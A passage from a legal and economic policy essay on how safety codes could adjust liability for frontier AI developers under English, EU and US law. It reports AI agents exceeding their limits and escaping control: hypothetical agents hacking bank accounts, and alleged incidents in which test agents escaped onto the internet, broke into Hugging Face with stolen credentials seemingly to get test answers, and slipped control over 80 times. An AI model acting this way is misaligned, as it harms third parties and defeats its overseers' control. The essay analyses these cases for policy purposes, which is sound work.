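| Evidential effect | q | 0.3 to 0.4 | £400,000 | £100,000 |
| Burden shift | q | 0.3 to 0.6 | £600,000 | £300,000 |
| Award adjustment of 25% | D | £10 million to £12.5 million | £375,000 | £75,000 |

In Britain the burden shift applies only in prosecutions, where D would be a fine, so the table uses a hypothetical civil version. Evidential effect can also lower D if the claimant broke the code. If the court reduced the damages by 25% for that reason, the firm's expected cost would fall from £300,000 to £225,000.

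Whether an adjustment changes a firm's decision depends on the cost of following the code. Assume for now that a firm that follows the code faces no liability, and that the firm cares only about money. If compliance costs £250,000, the firm will comply even if the code has no legal effect. At £350,000 it would ignore a code with no legal effect, but any of the three designs would lead it to comply. At £390,000 the award adjustment is no longer enough, at £500,000 only the burden shift works, and at £700,000 none of them does. An adjustment changes the decision only when the cost of compliance lies between the expected cost of ignoring the code without the adjustment and the expected cost with it. For the award adjustment, that range is £75,000 wide.

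The ranking would be different if the claim were stronger. With q at 0.9, evidence of a breach could raise q by at most 0.1, which is worth £100,000. A 25% increase in D would add £225,000. Evidential effect is therefore most useful where fault is hard to prove, and an award adjustment is most useful where claimants already have good cases.

### When claims are unlikely or cannot succeed

The three terms are multiplied together, so if p or q is zero, the expected cost is zero too. A burden shift therefore has no effect if nobody ever brings a claim, and it has little effect if p is very small. With p at 0.001, the expected cost of ignoring the code is £3,000, and the burden shift adds only another £3,000.

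Shavell gives several reasons why people may not sue even after serious harm. They may not know who caused it, as when lung cancer could have come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. The harm may appear only years later, or be spread across so many people that no single victim finds a claim worthwhile. A code does little to solve most of these problems, although one that requires firms to keep records might help victims trace the cause.

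A low q is easier to raise if the difficulty lies in proving fault. Suppose the 0.3 consists of a 40% chance of proving breach of duty and, if that succeeds, a 75% chance of proving causation. Shifting the burden of proof so that the first figure doubles to 80% would raise q to 0.6. But if the chance of proving causation were only 5%, the same shift would raise q from 0.02 to 0.04 and add just £20,000. If the law recognised no duty of care, q would stay at zero however clearly the firm had broken the code.

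### Firms that cannot pay

D can be much less than the amount a court awards, as the unpaid tribunal awards showed. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. They may therefore take too little care, or start a dangerous activity they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

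If the firm in the example has only £5 million, its expected cost falls to £150,000. The evidential effect adds £50,000 and the burden shift adds £150,000, each half as much as before. The award adjustment adds nothing, because a firm that cannot pay £10 million cannot pay £12.5 million. A percentage uplift is therefore the least effective of the three designs for a firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for.

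Limited assets reduce a firm's incentive to take care less under a negligence rule than under strict liability, where the firm pays for every accident it causes. Suppose the £5 million firm could halve p by spending £100,000. If this precaution also ended its liability, the firm would save £150,000 in expected damages, so it would take the precaution. If it still had to pay for the remaining accidents on the same terms, it would save only £75,000 and would not take it. This is why Shavell finds that negligence can induce proper care from some firms that could not pay in full. British codes fall between these two cases, because compliance helps a defendant but is not a complete defence.

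He also considers remedies that a code cannot provide by itself. The law could require a minimum level of assets, but this might exclude firms that ought to operate. For example, a chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of harm, while its expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out some owners who would willingly pay for the expected harm. The law could instead make a parent company liable, regulate safety directly or threaten managers with prison. The effect of threatening prison does not depend on the firm's assets, which is one reason a code that works through prosecutions may influence a nearly insolvent company when a civil claim would not.

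### How insurance changes the incentive

With full insurance, the insurer pays D and the firm pays a premium. If the insurer can tell whether the firm follows the code, it can charge a non-compliant firm about £300,000 more to cover the expected cost of the claims. With a burden shift, the difference would be £600,000. A non-compliant firm would pay the higher premium every time it renewed its policy, even if it never had an accident.

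If the insurer cannot tell whether a firm complies, the firm pays the same premium either way and has little financial reason to comply. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company that has $200 million and must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. It might skimp on training its operators if this affected neither its premium nor its cover. Without insurance, it would risk losing its own $200 million. Compulsory insurance can therefore reduce care, although it also makes more money available to victims and forces the owners to consider the expected harm when deciding whether to build the plant.

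Firms with few assets often have little reason to insure voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. Compulsory cover solves this, and would also restore the effect of an award adjustment if the policy had to cover the extra 25%.

A code can make insurance work better by giving insurers something to check. Shavell points out that insurers can verify a safety device more easily than they can observe behaviour. For example, an insurer could ask to see the written control scheme that the legionella code describes, but would find it harder to judge whether the responsible person was competent.

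### Settlement and reputation

Most disputes end before a judgment, but a code can still affect the settlement. Once someone has brought the £10 million claim, a 30% chance of success makes it worth £3 million on average. If each side expects to spend £500,000 on a trial and bear its own costs, the claimant should accept anything above £2.5 million and the firm should pay anything up to £3.5 million. Evidence of a breach that raises q from 0.3 to 0.4 moves this range to between £3.5 million and £4.5 million. If the code instead increases the award by 25%, the range becomes £3.25 million to £4.25 million.

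The code can also affect whether anyone brings a claim. If someone has lost £20,000 and has a 30% chance of winning, the claim is worth £6,000, so they would be unwise to spend £7,000 pursuing it. If the code raises that chance to 40%, the claim is worth £8,000, and a lawyer might take it on. The code has then raised the chance that a claim is brought (p) as well as the chance that it succeeds (q). This could matter a great deal for small claims, but it also gives people with weak claims something to bargain with, especially if the code is so vague that almost any firm has arguably broken it.

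Ignoring the code can also damage a firm's reputation, even if nobody brings a claim. If it creates a 10% chance of a scandal that would cost the firm £2 million in lost business, the expected cost is £200,000, well above the £75,000 from the award adjustment. Employment lawyers told researchers for Acas that some large companies cared more about their reputation than about tribunals. But a purely voluntary code could also give journalists and customers a standard to judge the firm by. Reputational damage should therefore be attributed to the code's legal effect only if that effect makes the breach more visible or more embarrassing, for example because a judge criticises the firm publicly.

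### Why vague standards can cause too much or too little care

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm knows exactly what it must do. But many legal standards use words such as "reasonable", and the firm learns what they require only after a court has decided. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows that this uncertainty has two opposite effects.

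A firm that might escape liability has less reason to prevent harm. Suppose a precaution costs £100,000 and reduces the probability of an accident, p, from 0.1 to 0.08. If every accident causes £10 million of harm and leads to a claim, the precaution prevents £200,000 of expected harm. But if the probability that the firm is held liable, q, stays at 0.3, the precaution reduces the firm's expected liability by only £60,000, so the firm will not take it.

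The firm may also take too much care, because extra care improves its chance of winning. Suppose it could spend £50,000 on records that do nothing for safety but reduce q from 0.3 to 0.2. It would save £100,000 in expected liability, so it would profit from spending that benefits no one else. The incentive is strong because a firm that falls slightly short of the standard often has to pay for the whole accident. Calfee and Craswell find that if the firm had to pay only for the extra harm its shortfall caused, it would no longer have an incentive to do too much, only an incentive to do too little.

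Uncertainty about a legal standard can lead a firm to take too much care or too little, depending partly on how vague the standard is. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that a firm tends to take too much care when it is slightly unsure what the standard requires, because a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of being held liable. When it is very unsure, extra care hardly changes that chance, so the firm tends to take too little.

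A clear code can reduce both problems by showing firms what courts are likely to expect. A code that only calls for "appropriate" measures does not help much. Firms may value the clarity for its own sake, and Baker and Raskolnikov note in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear.

But a precise standard has a drawback when the cost of taking care varies between firms. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) argues that a clear line leads many firms to take the same level of care, even though some could cheaply do more and others find the standard very expensive. With some uncertainty, firms choose different levels of care, and those with the lowest costs generally take more. Letting firms comply by equivalent means accommodates these differences more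 directly.

Uncertainty also complicates the size of an award adjustment. In the example, the firm expects to pay £300,000 for £1 million of expected harm, again assuming that every accident leads to a claim. Calfee and Craswell show that the traditional advice, to divide damages by the chance of having to pay them, is right only in special cases. Here it would mean multiplying damages by about 3.3, so a 25% uplift, which multiplies them by 1.25, looks far too small. But if firms pay for the whole accident and can reduce their chance of having to pay by taking more care, the best multiplier is smaller than 3.3 and may even be less than one. An uplift could then make an over-cautious firm even more cautious.

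### Following the letter of the code

A firm might do everything the code lists and nothing more. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) explains why this is rational under a negligence rule with a clear standard. Once a firm has taken enough care to escape liability, further care costs money and brings no legal benefit. The standard also leaves out precautions that courts cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. It usually doesn't limit how much of an activity someone does either, so a careful driver has no legal reason to make fewer trips.

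The risk that firms will do no more than the code requires depends on how much protection compliance gives them. If following the code reduces q from 0.3 to 0.1, the firm saves £200,000 by complying but still has an expected cost of £100,000. Another precaution that halved the remaining chance of a claim would be worth up to £50,000 to it. A safe harbour that reduced q to zero would raise the saving from compliance to £300,000, but the extra precaution would then be worth nothing to the firm.

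British codes mostly keep some of this incentive, as the case of the taxi driver within the speed limit showed. HSE's assurance about approved codes weakens the incentive for the matters those codes cover. An employer could also spend its safety budget on whatever the inspector can easily check and neglect a danger the code's drafters never considered.

### Why legislators combine liability with regulation

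Regulation can require precautions before any harm occurs, so it does not depend on someone suing or on the firm being able to pay. But the regulator often knows less about a firm's risks than the firm does. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better: the likelihood of a suit, the firm's ability to pay, the difference in knowledge, and administrative cost. Liability has the advantage on administrative cost because courts examine a defendant's care only if harm occurs, whereas regulators ordinarily have to check compliance whether or not it does (Shavell 2012, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*).

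In his 1983 model, a regulator that cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. If liability is strong enough, it makes the dangerous firms take more care than the standard requires, so the regulator can relax the standard a little for everyone else.

In his numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. Under regulation alone, the regulator should make every firm spend $86.12 on care. If firms also face liability, have $80,000 each and face a 90% chance that a victim sues, the best standard falls to $70, because most firms will choose to spend more than that. But if they have only $60,000 each and the chance of a lawsuit is 50%, the best standard goes back up to $86.12 and liability adds nothing, because no firm spends more than the regulator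 requires.

A code that increases liability will therefore improve safety in a regulated industry only if it gives some firms a reason to go beyond the regulations. Adding 25% to a very small expected cost probably won't give them one. Shifting the burden of proof is more likely to do so where weak evidence is the main obstacle to claims, but it cannot replace regulation where firms lack the money to pay or victims cannot trace the harm to its source.

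Kolstad and colleagues give a separate reason for combining regulation with liability, which applies even if every victim sues and every firm can pay. Firms that are very unsure what a court will require may take too little care. A regulatory minimum helps because firms can assume that the court will expect at least that much care, and perhaps more, so they tend to take more care as the minimum rises. The regulator should therefore usually set the minimum below the ideal level of care and rely on the threat of liability to raise care further. If firms were already taking too much care, a minimum would only add to the waste.

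This makes it harder to decide how strict a code should be. A code with a burden shift acts somewhat like a minimum, although a defendant can still escape liability by proving that it used equivalent means. If the code describes the ideal level of care and firms expect courts to demand even more, they may spend more than the extra safety is worth. If no claim could succeed, liability would not push firms beyond the code, and a minimum below the ideal would leave them taking too little care. Kolstad and colleagues suggest using regulation alone in that situation, which they think might arise when a harm is so new that its consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic.

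## What existing claims could a frontier AI safety code adjust?

A code would have something to adjust only if some claim against an AI developer could succeed. The likely defendants are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train general-purpose AI models, test their capabilities, then release them or use them internally. Many of these models can work as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction.

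In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give one example each of how misuse, an agent and an accident could cause severe harm. If a company releases a model without reasonable safeguards, a criminal might use it to create a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. An agent told by a user to make money might hack into bank accounts, although nobody intended it to. Researchers testing a model might ask it for a worm, which then escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the developer could plausibly be liable in all three cases under American tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence), but they found little if any case law on general-purpose models.

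English law is similarly untested. The best guide to it is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on non-deliberate harm by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. They drafted it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel backed by the Ministry of Justice. The UKJT published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out.

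The UKJT concluded that English law can largely deal with AI harm without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Contract comes first, and negligence applies where no contract covers the harm. A business that builds a product on a model has a contract with the developer, which may limit what the business can recover. A stranger whose computers are attacked has no contract and must rely on negligence, so strangers would gain most from a code that helps them prove carelessness.

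### Misuse by other people

English courts are reluctant to make one person pay for harm that someone else caused deliberately. In Smith v Littlewoods (1987), a Scottish case that English courts also follow, vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owners were not liable, because they had not known that anyone was lighting fires in it. An AI developer has a weaker defence than those owners, because it made its model and may well have studied how criminals could use it.

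Much therefore depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable. Legal IT Insider reports that the UKJT thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. A code could help a claimant show that harm was foreseeable. If it told developers to test whether their models could assist with cyberattacks, a developer would find it hard to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

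American courts also tend to excuse a defendant when someone else's misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that public warnings from experts and AI companies make AI misuse easier to foresee. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be socially undesirable. A court that took that view of AI would reject the claim even if the plaintiff proved that the developer broke a code.

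A code would help most in proving breach of duty. A claimant could compare the developer's testing and safeguards with those set out in the code, instead of relying entirely on experts to say what a reasonable developer would do. American courts already treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so giving a code evidential effect by statute would change less there than one might expect.

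Causation is likely to be the hardest stage. Someone whose bank login was stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Even if the victim identifies the model, the thief might have managed without it. If the thief would probably have got the same help from a freely available model, the victim would normally lose, because the developer's failure to block the thief's requests made no difference.

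Missing records can make this worse. But according to Robolawyer (2026), a legal blog, the UKJT's January draft said that where a defendant should have kept records and did not, a court may be generous towards the claimant's evidence and critical of the defendant's. A code that told developers to keep logs would strengthen the argument that they should have had them. The draft also discussed Fairchild v Glenhaven, in which workers could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused their cancer, and the House of Lords accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. Courts have kept that exception narrow, and extending it to a criminal's choice of software would be a large step.

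The final obstacle is that English negligence law readily compensates injury and property damage but usually not purely financial loss. In Spartan Steel v Martin (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £768 for metal that spoiled in its furnace, including the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover another £1,767 in lost profit on metal it could not process while the power was off.

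The same distinction would exclude much of the harm from a cyberattack. If an attack cut off a factory's power, the owner might recover for a damaged machine but not for a week of lost orders. It is less clear whether wiping data counts as property damage. The main exception is for defendants who took on responsibility to the claimant, for example by giving advice they knew the claimant would rely on. A developer has rarely done this for a stranger who never used its model. A code can show that a developer was careless, but it would not make the loss recoverable.

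### Harmful acts by AI agents

When an AI agent harms someone by doing something that nobody asked for, no criminal's act comes between the developer's conduct and the harm. But an AI system is not a legal person, so the victim cannot sue the agent, or hold a company liable for its actions as an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs. The victim has to show that a person or company was careless in building, testing or using it.

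The UKJT's draft suggested when a developer might owe a duty, using the example of a radiologist who relies on AI to interpret scans. According to Robolawyer, the question was whether the developer knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for users to detect, and likely to cause harm. A developer whose tests had shown its agents breaking into other systems would probably fit that description. But the draft stressed that liability for physical harm depends heavily on the facts.

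Breach is hard to prove because the developer holds the evidence about training and testing. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) proposes a "malfunction doctrine" to address this. It would apply when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect. The claimant could then put the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

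In the bank account example, the victim would have to prove that the agent broke in but would not need to identify the mistake in its training. The jury could still find for a developer that had not proved it took reasonable care, so the doctrine is milder than the burden shift for British safety codes. The doctrine is also easier for a victim to use, because outsiders may be able to see what the agent did, while evidence that the developer departed from a code may exist only in the developer's files.

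English law has a narrower rule of this kind. In Scott v London and St Katherine Docks (1865), bags of sugar fell on a man outside a warehouse, and the court held that the accident itself could be evidence of negligence. The rule applies when something under the defendant's control causes an accident that would not ordinarily happen if people took proper care. It could fit an agent that a developer runs in its own test environment, but it fits less well once a customer has given the agent its instructions, tools and passwords.

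Causation may be easier to prove than in misuse cases if logs record what the agent did, though several companies may share the blame. The developer might have trained the model badly, a second company might have removed a safeguard, and the user might have ignored a warning. A code could help a court divide responsibility between them, but only if it specified what each was supposed to do.

An emptied bank account is again a problem, because the loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan argues that American courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. That would cover an agent that stole money, but probably not one that honestly recommended a bad investment. Without such a change, a code would have few claims to adjust when agents cause only financial harm.

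### Large-scale accidents

A negligence claim is strongest when a model escapes during a developer's own tests. The nearest English precedent is Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970), in which young offenders escaped from supervision on an island, allegedly while their officers were asleep, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care because its officers were supposed to control the offenders. A developer that runs a dangerous experiment has at least as much control over where it takes place and who watches it as the Home Office had over the offenders' supervision.

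A code would also be easier to apply here than in many misuse cases. It could specify how to isolate a test environment, who should monitor it and when to stop the test. The claimant could then compare the developer's conduct with a definite standard. Causation is fairly clear where investigators can show that the worm infected a particular machine, but it becomes less clear as the damage spreads through other companies that had neglected their own security.

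The scale of the loss makes existing claims difficult to use. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability because its size would be "enormous" or "indeterminate", and no company can pay more than it has. Victims may be spread across many countries, and their claims could take years or decades to reach a final judgment. Some serious harms, such as election interference, may not involve any injury or property damage.

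Liability can also discourage developers from looking for danger. An internal test that reveals a risk may later help a claimant prove negligence, so a company may prefer not to run the test or not to record the result. In 2024 van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung thought legislators could address this by requiring companies to investigate and document risks, or by counting such work as evidence of care. But in his later article, Ramakrishnan argues that no change to the liability rules can adequately solve the problem, and that government or credibly neutral experts urgently need the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

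These positions differ little, because a legal requirement to investigate is itself regulation. They suggest that a code should call for tests and records directly. A code that only gave claimants more ways to use a company's records could make the problem worse.

### When the model counts as a product

Product liability could spare victims from having to prove carelessness. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes injury or damages private property, even if it took reasonable care. Robolawyer reports that the UKJT's draft said pure software is not "goods", so the Act does not cover an AI service used over the internet. The Act does cover a physical product that contains AI, such as a robot. Speakers at the UKJT's consultation event thought that Parliament, advised by the Law Commission, should decide whether to extend strict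 liability to software.

The European Union has already made that change. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. Individuals can claim for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost data, but businesses cannot claim. The Directive also excludes purely financial loss, and property and data used for professional purposes.

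Unlike British safety codes, the Directive also shifts the burden of proof in civil claims. A court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The court must also presume this if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Breaching a purely voluntary code would not trigger the presumption, but the code could still help show how safe people were entitled to expect the product to be.

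The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, came closer to the subject of a frontier AI code. It covered claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims against AI developers therefore still depend on each member state's law.

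American law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that courts usually declined to treat it as one unless it was part of a physical product. In 2025, in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the maker of a chatbot app after a teenager's suicide. That app was available to the public, but Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the activities that product liability does not cover well. The EU Directive has the same gap, because a model still in private testing is not yet on the market.

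### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest public incident so far happened during that kind of private testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on experimental models when agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

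On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta says OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

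OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true.

Bonta brought one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. He did not plead negligence. He wants orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, as well as civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

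With these claims, Bonta can seek penalties and orders without proving that a particular person suffered a compensable loss. A private victim such as Hugging Face would have a harder time suing for negligence. It could make a good case that OpenAI owed it a duty and caused the intrusion, but much of its loss may be staff time and investigation costs. A court might treat this as purely financial loss, since copying a dataset leaves the original intact.

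A safety code could support Bonta's argument that OpenAI's testing was unfair to the public. It would also weaken any defence based on what other developers do, because a whole industry can fall short of a published standard. Bonta already tries to hold OpenAI to its own standards, alleging that it broke its internal policies and misled people about its safeguards. But a company can write undemanding policies or make vaguer promises, which it could not do with a code written by someone else.

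An award adjustment would add little to the penalties, which are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, and a 25% uplift would add $100,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement or affected customer as a separate violation. But the court orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, and a percentage adjustment would not affect those orders. A judge could instead use the code when deciding what OpenAI must change.

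### Proposals to widen liability

British politicians are less satisfied with the law than the UKJT is. Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation* reports that in 2024 the government said early findings from its review suggested that it "can be hard to hold AI developers to account" under existing laws. Businesses that used AI might be liable for risks they could not understand or reduce. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, said in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. It wanted whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

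Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms" among ten critical gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The committee suggests that five approaches may be needed together, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights with remedies. It also notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British victim might therefore win in an English court and still have to enforce the judgment abroad.

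A duty to prevent harm would not necessarily let victims sue. Breaching the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is a crime, but victims have never been able to sue over a breach. If Parliament followed that model, it would create an offence, and a code could shift the burden of proof in prosecutions for it. No existing offence is an obvious candidate. The 1974 Act requires employers to protect the public from risks to health and safety, which might cover an AI accident that endangered people but would not cover a purely financial cyberattack.

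American proposals tend to give victims stronger claims. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm from defective ones. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would go further and make those who develop and release the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm from those systems. The institute compares this with the existing rule for ultra-hazardous activities.

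Its main argument is that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect, because the design, training and safety decisions are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". This is overstated, because claimants can get documents through litigation and Bonta's office has already obtained some information. But Bonta had subpoena powers and still complains that OpenAI withheld most of what he wanted. An individual claimant would have less money and would first need enough evidence to start a claim.

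American courts could apply strict liability to AI without new legislation by classing frontier development as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, but note that courts rarely add activities to this category and usually do not hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they have already sold.

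Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because it takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer. A model might help thousands of researchers while occasionally helping a criminal. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the criminal's damage but could not charge for all the good the research did, so it might hold back a model worth releasing. This argument is weaker for a careless internal test, because the public gains little from poor containment and a developer can usually improve containment without giving up the research.

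A code on reasonable care would matter much less under strict liability. The claimant would not have to prove breach of duty, so evidence that the developer had departed from the code would be unnecessary, and shifting the burden of proof on breach would achieve nothing. Evidence that the developer had followed the code would not defeat the claim either. Causation and loss would still be in dispute, but a code would be of little help in settling them unless it required the developer to keep records.

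However, an award adjustment would have more effect if the claimant did not have to prove breach. In the earlier £10 million example, removing that requirement would raise the chance of success from 30% to 75%, so a 25% uplift would add £187,500 to the expected cost of ignoring the code, rather than £75,000.

The institute's bill would remove the need to prove negligence only for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. A code could still help decide smaller claims, such as one from a company whose machines an escaped agent had damaged.

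## Which AI laws and proposals already link codes to liability?

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the main code already in use for frontier AI developers. It affects what a developer has to show a regulator but has no direct effect on private claims. American legislators have more often used standards to protect defendants, although few of those protections apply to frontier AI.

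### What signing the EU Code does

The Code fills in duties that the EU's AI Act states only broadly. Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 56 provides for codes that explain how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the current Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

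Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer first sets limits on the risk it will accept. It then assesses whether a new model could, for example, escape human control or help someone carry out a cyberattack, and releases the model only if the risks are within those limits. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose these limits themselves.

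According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, but Meta has declined. A signatory may "rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a recognised European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission expects such a developer to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, perhaps by comparing them with the Code's. The developer may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

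This is a little like the burden shift for British safety codes, because a developer can use equivalent means but has to justify them. The burden begins much earlier, though, because Meta has to explain its methods even if nothing has gone wrong, whereas a British prosecutor must first prove that the employer departed from the code. The Commission can fine a developer only after finding that it broke the Act intentionally or negligently, and the Act does not presume that a developer is guilty because it did not sign.

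The Act uses the phrase "presumption of conformity" only for European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that official standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Commentators often say that signing the Code also gives a developer this presumption, and CSET, for example, calls it a strong incentive to sign. The Code, however, states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The difference may be small in practice, because the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. It would matter if a signatory followed every measure and still left a danger that the drafters had missed. The signatory could cite the Code in its defence, but the Act does not require the Commission to presume that it complied.

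Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must take the developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine. The Code can therefore change the amount, as the Acas Code does, but Article 101 doesn't specify by how much.

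None of this gives an injured person a new claim. Even the Code's complaints process for copyright holders leaves their other legal remedies unchanged, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code could still help injured people indirectly, because signatories must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years and a court might order them to disclose those records. Without a court order, an injured person would probably see little, since signatories publish only summaries of their safety reports, and only in some circumstances.

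The new Product Liability Directive offers another indirect route to liability, because breaking a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume that a product is defective. A claimant could argue that Article 55 is such a requirement and use a departure from the Code as evidence that the developer broke Article 55. Courts might not accept this argument, because Article 55 regulates how a developer manages risk rather than setting a safety standard for the finished product.

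### The first enforcement of the EU rules

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and a similar one at Anthropic, which said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

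In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing their answers. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to begin that month or in January.

The Commission may not have power over these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and both companies were running tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt the Act covers this.

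If the lawyers are right, a signatory could break a promise about how it tests models without risking a fine. The Code covers risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but the fines are for breaches of the Act. The Code's legal force depends on the underlying legal duty, as with the British codes.

### American defences for following a standard

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is an older model for protecting businesses that follow a standard. Suppose hackers steal customers' personal data from a shop, and the customers sue in tort, alleging inadequate security. The shop has a complete defence if it proves that it had and followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

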